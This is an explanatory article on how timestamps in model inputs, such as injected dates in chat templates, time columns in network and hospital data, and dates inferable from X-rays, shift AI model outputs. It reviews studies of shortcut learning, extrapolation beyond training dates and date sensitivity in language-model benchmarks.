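# How Timestamps in the Input Change What AI Models Output

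## What is a timestamp doing in a model's input?

A timestamp is any date or time that reaches an AI model along with the case it has to judge, such as the admission time in a hospital record, the date in the corner of a photograph, or a line with today's date that software adds before a question to a chatbot. The right answer depends on the timestamp in some cases, but even in the many cases where it doesn't, many models' answers and probabilities shift when only the date changes.

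*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) gives an example using Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. A multiple-choice question asked the model to find all the zeros of x² + 1 in ℤ₂, the number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is x = 1. With Monday 10 February 2025 in its input, the model computed 1² + 1 = 2, treated 2 as nonzero and chose the option that there are no zeros. With Wednesday 12 February, it computed 1² + 1 = 0 and chose the right option. In ordinary use, code that ships with the model adds the date, so a person who sends the same question on both days sends two different prompts.

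A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, some rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input on the same setup gives the same output. Zahran and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning their baseline date and getting every answer back byte for byte. Since the Llama models encode the day of the month as a single token, the Monday and Wednesday prompts differ in exactly one token, and the date must have caused the flip. Other answers flipped too, with a median of 6.6% of test items changing in one direction or the other between two dates from 2024 to 2026.

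A model's output is whatever it returns, whether a label, a number, a passage of text or a set of probabilities. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it selects. For multiple-choice questions, *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of the tokens for A, B, C and D at the point where the answer letter belongs. The token with the highest probability is the model's choice, and that probability is its confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the model is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct; if only 60% are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. A date can therefore do harm by changing the model's confidence, even if the answer stays the same. A model that picks the same letter with 90% confidence on Monday and 60% on Wednesday gives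 its user less reason to double-check on Monday.

### When a date is irrelevant

Write f(x, t) for the output of a model on case x with timestamp t. The timestamp is irrelevant to x when the correct answer to x is the same at every time. A model that handles such a case properly satisfies

f(x, t) = f(x, t′) for any two times t and t′.

The answer to the algebra question, 1 + 1 = 0 in ℤ₂, is the same on every date. But a person born on 3 May 1990 is 35 on 2 May 2026 and 36 the next day, so a model that gave the same age on both days would be wrong on one of them.

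Whether a date is irrelevant therefore depends on both the date and the question. Today's date is essential when a user asks someone's age but useless if the user then asks about polynomials, and the software adds it without any information about which question will follow. What counts as equal output is also a choice. One can require the same wording, the same final answer or the same confidence, and a model may meet one of these standards but fail another.

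Measuring the effect of irrelevant dates requires test questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check all their datasets, nearly 29,000 items in total, and it classed none as time-dependent. A human check of a sample would make this result more convincing, since a model did the classifying and found no exceptions among so many items. There is little doubt, though, that the mathematics and programming problems are time-independent.

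### Four routes into the input

In a table, the timestamp is a column like any other. A hospital may keep one row per patient with age, blood pressure and time of admission. Software typically splits the time into several numbers (year, month, weekday, hour) before it is given to a predictor. If the weekday helps to predict the outcome in the training records, the predictor will use it as it would use blood pressure, whatever the reason for the connection.

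Images can carry dates in two places. Some cameras and scanners stamp the date into the picture itself, so a model that receives the pixels also receives the date. An image file can also hold a creation time in its metadata, the fields stored alongside the pixels. Image software commonly decodes the pixels and drops the metadata, so the model receives the creation time only if someone's code passes it on.

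Language models receive dates as text. The most common is the injected date, which is the current date that software, rather than the user, adds to a prompt. When an assistant searches the web, the system also pastes pages or excerpts into the prompt, including any publication dates and "last updated" lines they contain. The prompt format that Meta documents for its Llama models puts such material under a separate role, named "ipython", between the user's question and the model's reply. A single prompt can therefore contain several conflicting timestamps.

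### How the date gets into a prompt

A language model receives a conversation as one long string. The chat template, which is code shipped with the model, assembles this string from the separate messages. The system prompt comes near the start of the string, before the user's message, and usually contains the developer's instructions.

*Llama 3.1*, Meta's documentation page for the format, gives a complete example in which the user asks for the capital of France. The model's input begins with a marker for the start of the text and a header for the system role. The next line gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as December 2023. The line after that is "Today Date: 23 July 2024", followed by the instruction to be a helpful assistant and then the user's question.

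Developers have not always expected the extra lines. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rstaruch described passing a one-line system message through a Llama 3.2 model's template and finding the two date lines above it, and asked whether Meta intended this. A participant labelled on the site as a member of the Meta Llama organisation replied that it did, and added that Llama 3.2, unlike Llama 3.1, uses the current date unless the developer overrides it.

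Even that depends on the software around the model. Another participant in the thread complained that the date always came out as 26 July 2024, although it was already November. Zahran and colleagues describe the likely cause. The Llama 3.2 template calls a function that reads the host computer's clock, but older releases of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs the template, lack that function, so the template falls back on 26 July 2024. They found the same date in a public leaderboard's logged prompts from a run on 27 September 2024.

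Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models whose template inserts the current date, but Zahran and colleagues report that it inserts 26 July 2024 every day unless the caller supplies a date. The second account looks right, since it matches the contrast between Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in the reply to rstaruch. The apparent error doesn't affect the measurements of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who wrote the date into each prompt themselves. The default date matters to developers because, without a supplied date, Llama 3.1 runs with the same wrong date every day, while a correctly installed Llama 3.2 runs with the current date, which changes at midnight.

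Zahran and colleagues went through the templates of all six models in their study. Five of them read the clock.

| Model | Where the date comes from | How 14 July 2026 appears | Knowledge cutoff in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | host's clock | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | fixed at 26 Jul 2024 unless the caller supplies one | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 |
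| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | host's clock | 14 July 2026 | June 2025 |
| Granite-3.3-8B (IBM) | host's clock | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral) | host's clock | 2026-07-14 | 1 October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | host's clock | 2026-07-14 | June 2024 |

The templates also differ in how easily a developer can remove the date, sometimes by accident. Granite and Mistral put it in a default system message, so a developer who writes their own system message removes the date too. The Llama templates keep the date lines and add the developer's message below them.

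Anyone can download the template and read it. But when a model runs on a company's servers, the company can add the date after the developer sends the request. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, tested this in August 2025 through OpenAI's API, which lets other people's software send requests to its models. He asked GPT-5 for the current date and got the correct one. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and got the correct date in French. OpenAI's hidden text was still there alongside his instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same with the later GPT-5.1.

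They also tested Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose default template contains no date. When they called a Qwen3 model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, it still gave the correct date, 10 July 2026. The model is unlikely to have guessed this. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with no date to go on name a year close to the end of their training data. The correct day and month must have come from somewhere in the input.

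A developer can state a different date in the prompt, but the model may not use it. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, opens with a post by a developer building tests for a scheduling agent. The prompts contained search results from a particular day, so the agent had to treat that day as the present. The developer instructed four models to treat 6 February 2026 as today. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models did so. GPT-5-mini gave the date as 12 February, and its output said that it had followed a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. This is an anecdote, apparently with one try per model, but it shows that the injected date can override the developer's.

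### Why assistants get the date at all

Who the president is, whether a conference has already happened, and which day "next Friday" means all depend on when the user asks. A model's weights can't supply the current date because they are fixed when training ends.

Models learn which year to give as the current one from their training data, an effect van Adrichem and colleagues traced in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. Before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the models named different years depending on how the researchers asked for the current year. Afterwards they named 2023 every time, the most frequent year in the tuning data. When the researchers moved every year in that data forward by 200 and tuned the smaller model again, it gave the current year as 2223.

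A line in the prompt easily corrects this. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt stating the year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model repeated the stated year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a copy not trained with such prompts.

The correction is limited, however, and a model can report today's date correctly while still writing as if it were another year. The same researchers had the models continue phrases of the form "In 1988 there" and checked whether the next word was "was" or something like "is" or "will". The year at which the model switches from past to present tense shows where it places the present when it isn't asked directly. In the copy with practice, the date line moved that year to the right place in 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the larger models they tried, reached 53.3%,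 although it named the stated year correctly every time.

Companies also do this so that developers don't have to. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply written in OpenAI's name confirms that the company appended a sentence with the knowledge cutoff to the system message of GPT-4o mini, an earlier small model. According to the reply, the model was more likely to be wrong about events of the last year without this sentence, and OpenAI did not want to rely on every developer to read the documentation and add it by hand.

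That is a sensible default for a chatbot, but developers who need to know exactly what their model reads tend to dislike it. The hidden text is also not always correct. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4's permanent system prompt held the current date next to a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, while a reply in the thread gave the documented cutoff as 31 August 2025. Willison asked for official documentation of everything that goes into the model. The developer with the scheduling agent asked for a way to switch the date off, or at least override it.

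Meanwhile, timestamps are becoming more common in model inputs. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an experimental setting to its Agents API, which runs models through long tasks with tools. When developers turn the setting on, the model periodically receives the current time, so a single input accumulates a series of timestamps.

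## Why do models trained on records and images come to depend on the clock?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training records. If most of the records with one label come from particular times, using the time reduces those errors, and the model comes to depend on it.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest predictors, and the mechanism is easy to see there. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For the weight on time, the slope of the usual error measure is

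Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) tᵢ

where tᵢ is the timestamp of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the case has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the weight starts at zero. If the model has so far given the late cases probabilities that are too low, the sum comes out negative and training raises the weight. The weight stays at zero only if the model's remaining errors have no linear relation to time. The formula contains nothing about why late cases differ from early ones, so an accident of data collection moves the weight just as a real change in the world would.

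If a laboratory photographs its healthy plants in May and its diseased plants in August, the month separates the two groups perfectly. The month is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. A model that relies on it will give a false alarm when a grower photographs a healthy plant the following August. Leakage is a related fault, in which the training data contain information that reveals the label but will be absent or different when the model is used. A timestamp leaks the label if, for instance, the people who labelled the data worked from a list of times.

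### Attacks on a timetable

Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic for attacks. Labelled examples of real attacks are scarce, so researchers often build a small network and attack it themselves, on a schedule. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity did this for CIC-IDS2017, one of the best-known datasets in the field. According to *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025), recording ran from 9 am on Monday 3 July 2017 to 5 pm on Friday 7 July, with only normal traffic on the Monday. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024) lists password guessing against a file-transfer service from 9:20 to 10:20 on Tuesday, and a flooding attack called DoS Hulk from 10:43 to 11:00 on Wednesday.

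The time of a flow greatly narrows the possible labels, though it doesn't settle the label alone because normal traffic continued during the attacks. Every flow on Monday is harmless, while an unusual flow at 10:50 on Wednesday is very likely to be part of the flood. *Building an Efficient Intrusion Detection System* (2019) describes how the dataset's makers also used the timestamp to label each flow, together with its addresses, ports and protocol. A model that receives the timestamp therefore receives some of the information used to assign the labels, which is leakage in the strict sense.

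Some researchers remove the timestamp column before training. *A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (2019) leaves out the timestamp, the flow's identifier and both network addresses, on the grounds that these fields either carry no information or are products of the simulated environment. Repairing the dataset does not replace this step. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists improved versions of CIC-IDS2017 whose makers corrected or rewrote the software that turns raw packets into flows. They ran it on the same packets, so the attacks still happen at the same times.

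In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) measured how much a model can gain from such a timetable. They used a newer dataset of traffic between internet-connected devices. It contains 3,617,388 flows, each a summary of one exchange between two machines, and about a fifth of them are attacks. The dataset's makers recorded normal traffic first, then each type of attack in a separate period over the following days.

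Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on each of four sets of features. Comparing two of these sets shows the effect of time. One has 55 features describing how the traffic behaved, such as volumes, packet sizes and durations, and the other adds six timestamps. Roy and Minu tested each model on attacks from recording sessions it had not trained on. Their main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for normal traffic and a score for attacks. Misses and false alarms lower both scores. They also reported recall, the share of attacks a model catches, for each type of attack.

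| Model | Macro-F1, behaviour only | Macro-F1, with timestamps | ARP spoofing recall, behaviour only | ARP spoofing recall, with timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (trees built in sequence) | 92.58% | 99.28% | 35.66% | 99.50% |
| Random forest (trees built independently) | 92.59% | 97.37% | 35.66% | 47.59% |
| Neural network | 92.55% | 84.07% | 35.52% | 65.72% |
| Linear model | 90.62% | 90.62% | 35.48% | 35.48% |

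The effect is clearest in the ARP spoofing columns. An intruder using this attack diverts other machines' traffic through their own, and the resulting flows look much like ordinary local traffic. No model caught much more than a third of them from behaviour alone. With six timestamps, LightGBM caught 99.5%, although the timestamps contain no information about what the traffic was doing.

The rise in LightGBM's macro-F1 is weaker evidence. Roy and Minu repeated each experiment with three random splits of the data, and without timestamps the score had a standard deviation of about 8 points, more than the 7 points that the timestamps added. LightGBM's recall on ARP spoofing varied by less than half a point across the splits, both with and without timestamps, so that jump is unlikely to be due to chance.

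The trees gained because of the kind of question they ask. A decision tree puts a series of yes-or-no questions to a case, each about one feature. Two questions about time are enough to fence off a period, and further questions can then separate attacks from normal traffic inside it. Roy and Minu write such a rule as

w · 𝟙(t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end) · ∏ⱼ 𝟙(xⱼ ≤ θⱼ)

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the xⱼ are behavioural features, the θⱼ are thresholds and w is what the rule adds to the score. A linear model has only a single term for each timestamp, w_t·t, which can make later traffic more suspicious or less suspicious but can't single out a Wednesday. The linear model did give the timestamps some weight, about 0.26 on average against as much as 5.92 for a behavioural feature, and its score didn't move.

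The neural network got worse, mainly on denial-of-service floods, where its average recall fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57 points. Those figures fit two runs close to 100% and one close to 18%. If that is what happened, the timestamps made training unreliable, with poor recall in one run out of three, and the average poorly represents a typical run.

Testing on separate recording sessions, though sensible, didn't expose the shortcut because the held-out sessions for each attack came from the same period as the training sessions, so a rule tied to that period still worked. The rule would fail only on test data from later dates, which Roy and Minu didn't use. How much LightGBM's performance would drop in real use is therefore unknown, but future spoofing attacks will have no connection to the dates when the dataset's attacks were staged.

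Time can leak into an evaluation even without a timestamp column, because records made moments apart resemble each other. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) criticises studies of CIC-IDS2017 that split the data at random, since this can put overlapping stretches of the same conversation in both the training and test sets. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) makes the same objection to dividing the packets of one session between the two sets. A model tested this way can recognise the session without having learned to recognise the attack.

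When Roy and Minu switched LightGBM to a random split, its attack recall rose from 89.25% to 94.45% on behavioural features and by 14 points on a feature set that also included ports and application details. But on behavioural features, the share of its alarms that were real attacks fell from 86.78% to 73.44%. When the features included timestamps, the choice of split barely changed recall (99.86% against 99.42%), presumably because the model could already use them to identify the attack periods.

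### Blood tests at four in the morning

In hospital records, time and label are often connected for a good reason, whereas in the network datasets the connection was an artefact of a laboratory schedule.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated over one year at two large hospitals in Boston. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they compared how well the test's result and its timing predicted whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after the study year ended. Every model used the patient's age, sex and race. The result models added the measured value and any flag marking it as high or low. The timing models added the hour of the day, the day of the week and, for patients who had taken the same test before, the time since the previous one. The models allowed curved relationships, so a white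 blood cell count could be a bad sign both when very high and when very low.

For 174 of the tests, the timing, the result, or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of these tests (68%).

The clearest example is white blood cell counts, where a normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am. Similarly, patients with a normal count on a Sunday survived at about the same rate as patients with an abnormal count on a Wednesday.

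The mere fact that a test had been ordered was associated with a patient's odds of death. After adjustment for age, sex and race, patients with a white blood cell count on record, whatever the result, had 1.45 times the odds of death of patients without one. For 22 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test had lower odds of death. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

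Much of the 68% figure comes from the time elapsed since the previous test, not from the hour of the day. That interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests for which the researchers modelled consecutive pairs, ahead of the measured value (56) and the hour (47). When the models received only one test per patient, and so no interval, the hour was best for 104 tests and the value for 106. The hour did better at predicting whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, where it was the best single predictor for 46 of 107 tests and the value for only 16.

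The 4 am timestamp is indirect evidence that a doctor was worried enough to order a blood test in the middle of the night, and much of what worried the doctor may appear nowhere else in the data. Discarding the timestamp as a shortcut would therefore be a mistake. Some of the relation between test time and patient outcome may also be biological, since the levels of certain substances in the blood vary over the day. Agniel and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and they regard timing as a signal to model explicitly.

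But the signal depends on hospital routine. If the wards began to draw everyone's blood at 4 am so that results were ready for the morning round, the hour would no longer indicate that a clinician was worried, and a model trained on the old records would underestimate stable patients' chances of survival. Agniel and colleagues say that such a model, even if accurate, might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. They also point out that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. The hour is evidence about the patient's condition but doesn't affect it, so a wrongly recorded hour changes the prediction even though the patient is just as ill.

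Whether time carries real information therefore depends on what links it to the outcome and whether that link will last. Rush hour makes roads busy every weekday, so a traffic model should use the hour. The 4 am effect will last as long as the hospital's routines do. The timetable of a staged attack stopped applying when the recording ended.

### Dates that a model can find in the pixels

A developer can at least delete the time column from a table, but an image has no such column, and a model may still be able to estimate when it was taken.

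Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York took between 2008 and 2016. They trained models to predict, from the image alone, whether there was a fracture and 19 other facts, including the patient's sex, the scanner and the priority of the order. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. The scanner's model was the easiest to predict, with a perfect score. Separate models predicted numerical quantities, and the most predictable of these was the year of the scan, with an R² of 0.39, meaning that the predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in the year. The equipment is one plausible clue to the year, since the scanner was the largest source of differences between the images and hospitals replace their scanners over time.

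The researchers then asked whether the fracture model relied on facts of this kind. Their measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fracture image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without a fracture, so that guessing earns 0.5. On ordinary test images the model scored 0.78. They then built harder test sets by pairing each of the 207 fracture images with a fracture-free image that resembled it in other respects:

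| How the fracture-free images matched the fracture images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

Once the images with and without fractures came from similar patients, scanners, departments and dates, the model did no better than guessing. It had evidently been detecting the circumstances in which fractures were common rather than the fractures themselves.

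The process variables in the last row included the scanner, the department, the technician and others as well as the date, and the study doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the date. The model was also fairly crude. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, which may have removed most of the detail needed to see a hairline crack. A stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, trained on Australian images, scored 0.99 both on randomly chosen test images and after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. Gale's model first cropped the picture to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. A model can thus avoid relying on circumstances, at least when it has a clear enough view of what it is supposed to detect.

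Forensic researchers who try to work out when a photograph was taken also find that time and content are entangled. They want a model to rely on traces of the camera's age, such as defects that accumulate in its sensor. Jöchl and Uhl (2023), in *Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation*, warn that images taken close together in time usually share some content, and that a neural network can sort them by that content instead. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a critical review, concludes that one published method meant to date pictures by their defective pixels relied on other traces, most likely the content.

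A timestamp printed into an image should be the easiest kind for a model to use, since networks can be trained to read one. *Intelligent Recognition of Time Stamp Characters in Solar Scanned Images from Film* (2019) describes a network that reads the hour and minute printed on old film pictures of the Sun. It is less certain whether a model has ever used a printed timestamp as a shortcut. The nearest documented case concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which pictures of cartons often have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and sometimes a timestamp in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) examines a widely used image classifier that relies on the watermark to recognise cartons. The paper considers reliance on the timestamp unlikely because the usual preparation of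 the images crops away the corners. A model that receives whole images, as medical models often do, wouldn't have that protection.

### After the last day of training

Hours and weekdays repeat, so a model in use receives values that were in its training data. Calendar dates don't repeat, so every date the model receives in use is later than the last one in its training data, and the gap grows daily. A model that depends on the date must therefore extrapolate, and the result depends on the type of model.

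Take a logistic model with invented numbers. Its training dates run evenly from day 0 to day 730, with a mean of 365 and a standard deviation of 211. Developers commonly standardise such a feature, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that day 730 becomes (730 − 365)/211 = 1.73. Suppose training gives the standardised date a weight of 0.8. The model's probability for a case on day d is then

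p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + 0.8·(d − 365)/211))

where s is the contribution of everything else about the case. For a case that would otherwise be at 50%, s is 0. For one that would otherwise be at 10%, it is about −2.2.

| Day | Standardised date | Case otherwise at 50% | Case otherwise at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 (middle of training) | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 730 (end of training) | 1.73 | 80% | 31% |
| 1095 (one year later) | 3.46 | 94% | 64% |
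| 1460 (two years later) | 5.19 | 98% | 88% |

Each year multiplies the odds by about four. If the system raises an alarm at 50%, the case that should be at 10% triggers it from about day 945, seven months after the training data end, though nothing about the case has changed. The weight of 0.8 may have been reasonable for the training period, perhaps because positive cases really did become more common over those two years as a clinic started to take referrals. But the formula continues the trend at the same rate indefinitely.

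A decision tree, by contrast, treats all dates after its last time threshold the same. Training places thresholds between values that occur in the data, so none can lie beyond the last training date. If the last threshold is day 700, then days 701, 1095 and 5000 all give the same answer. The same is true of a sum or an average of many trees. In the example, a tree that had learned a rate of 80% positive cases for the final month would keep the date's contribution at that level for all later dates.

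That is safer than extending a trend indefinitely, but the last stretch of the training data may be a poor guide to the future. In Roy and Minu's dataset, the last attack was DNS beaconing, in which a compromised machine sends its controller small messages disguised as address look-ups. Only 0.15% of the flows in those recordings were attacks. A tree that had learned to use the date would treat all later traffic as if it came from that period, so it would probably miss attacks. How many would depend on how well its other rules worked without the date.

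Neural networks can go either way. Many of them consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this for a classifier. Take almost any input x and multiply all its features by a growing factor α. From some point on, αx stays within a single region, where the score for each class k has the form

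f_k(αx) = α(V_k · x) + a_k

with fixed numbers V_k and a_k. The class whose score rises fastest pulls away from the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. A lead of 5 over a single rival already means a confidence of 99.3%, and as α grows the confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes V_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very mild condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

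The theorem doesn't quite describe a moving date either, because it scales the whole input, while a later date increases only one feature. Part of the argument still applies, since a straight line through a finite number of such regions must also eventually stay in one of them. If the class scores in that last region respond differently to the date, confidence approaches 100%, as in the logistic example. If they respond equally, confidence levels off, as in a tree. Which of these happens depends on what the network learned, and the theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't establish whether three years counts as far away.

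None of these models becomes less confident merely because a date is new. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network does, because it scores a case by its distance from the training examples and gives every class nearly the same probability when the case is far from all of them. They also show that the usual correction for overconfidence, dividing all the scores by a constant, can't fix this problem in a ReLU network, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit after the division.

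### Midnight, time zones and units

A timestamp can also mislead a model when the date is well within the training range, because software has to convert it into numbers first and can do this wrong in several ways.

When the hour of the day is entered as a plain number, it drops from 23.98 at 23:59 to 0 a minute later. In a logistic model with a weight of 0.1 per hour, a case that stands at 92% just before midnight falls to 50% just after. The input gives the model no indication that the two times are adjacent, because their values are almost as far apart as possible. Weekdays numbered from 0 to 6 have the same break once a week, and days numbered from 1 to 365 have it at New Year. A decision tree can't isolate the night with a single split, because the hours from 10 pm to 6 am sit at both ends of the scale.

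A common remedy places the hours on a circle by replacing the hour h with two numbers, sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24). One minute before midnight these are −0.004 and 1.000, and at midnight they are 0 and 1, so the jump disappears. In a linear model, though, the two numbers can only produce a daily curve with one peak and one trough, which wouldn't suit traffic with a morning and an evening rush.

Time zones cause an error that is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital in Boston trains a model on local times, but the live system sends it times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of Boston in winter and four in summer. In winter, a blood test at 11 pm reaches the model as a test at 4 am, the hour that Agniel and colleagues found to be such a bad sign. A test at 8 pm on Sunday arrives as one at 1 am on Monday, so the weekday is wrong too. A check for missing or impossible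 entries would not catch these errors, because every shifted time is valid.

Using the wrong unit causes much larger errors. Computers often store a time as the number of seconds, milliseconds or nanoseconds since the start of 1970. Midnight UTC on 1 January 2023 is 1,672,531,200,000 in milliseconds, but the same number read as nanoseconds is about 28 minutes past midnight on 1 January 1970. If the logistic model from the example had been trained on recent dates in nanoseconds and then received milliseconds, the date would fall decades before the training period, and the model would give almost any case a probability of nearly zero. If it had been trained on milliseconds and then received nanoseconds, the probability would be nearly 100%.

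Engineers at the online marketplace Etsy came close to a mismatch of this kind. *The Problem with Timeseries Data in Machine Learning Feature Systems* describes how the company began to supply its models with very recent events, such as items a shopper had just added to the cart, each with a timestamp. The training data was in Avro, a file format with a special type for timestamps, and the engineers had marked theirs as milliseconds. A colleague who built recommendation models warned them that three common data tools, Pandas, NumPy and Spark, would read these values as date objects with nanosecond precision. A model could then have trained on one unit and received another in use, without any error message.

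The post reports no damage. The warning came soon after the engineers had made the new features available for training, and they worried about silent failures later. When they diagrammed every form a timestamp took in Etsy's systems, they found so many that they stopped treating the problem as a single bug. They had chosen the timestamp type because it keeps its meaning when passed between programs, which is normally good practice. But their models needed only a whole number in a known unit, so the engineers agreed to store times as counts of milliseconds.

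## How much does the current date change a language model's answers?

In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had become lazy. Its answers were shorter, and it sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI replied that the change was not intentional and it was looking into a fix. Some users suggested that the model had learned from people to slow down before the holidays, and that it did so when its prompt gave a December date. This idea became known as the winter break hypothesis.

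Rob Lynch, who was head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested whether the month affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. In a post quoted by Willison (2023), he describes repeatedly sending the model the same request to program a machine-learning task without libraries, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. Over 477 completions for each month, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. The post doesn't state the unit, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that Lynch counted characters. The December answers were 212 characters, or 5%, shorter. Using a t-test, Lynch found that a gap this large would have a probability of about 2 in 10 million if the month made no difference.

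Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed the result. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) describes his objection that the answer lengths don't follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that the t-test assumes. Arawjo ran a test suited to data that isn't normally distributed and found no difference. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, he also couldn't reproduce Lynch's finding and thought the gap too small for users to notice.

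The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares averages, and the average of 477 answers follows a bell curve closely even if the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are extremely long. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication attempt with 80 answers per month that found no significant difference, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters between individual answers. With that much variation, 80 answers per month would reveal a true gap of 212 characters only a little more than half the time.

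Lynch's design is a bigger problem. He compared two months on one task, so even a real gap wouldn't show that December was responsible, since any two dates might produce one. A test of whether December stands out would have to compare many dates.

### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published such a comparison in September 2026, using nine open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and OpenAI. They wrote each date of 2024 into the system prompt in turn and kept everything else the same. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output. For each model and dataset, they reported the gap between its best date and its worst, in percentage points:

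| Dataset | Task | Average gap over nine models | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | school science, multiple choice | 1.46 | 0.33 | 2.53 |
| MMLU | questions from 57 subjects, multiple choice | 2.30 | 1.38 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.80 | 2.43 | 6.06 |
| HumanEval | writing short Python programs | 4.81 | 1.83 | 7.32 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics, with written working | 7.75 | 3.03 | 14.42 |

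The sixth dataset tested translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The best and worst dates differed by 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU points on average, depending on the language, and by 2.84 at most. Translation researchers often report improvements of less than one point.

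In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen pairs, the larger model had the narrower gap on GSM8K, most clearly for Gemma (3.03 points against 8.33). The larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models had the wider gap (14.42 points against 12.88). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that a model's size doesn't protect it from the date's effect, but of these pairs, only GPT-OSS supports that conclusion.

Two common prompting techniques didn't remove the effect. Putting five solved examples before each multiple-choice question reduced the average gap only from 2.52 points to 2.27. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the MMLU questions varied more from date to date when it was asked to reason step by step first than when it answered directly.

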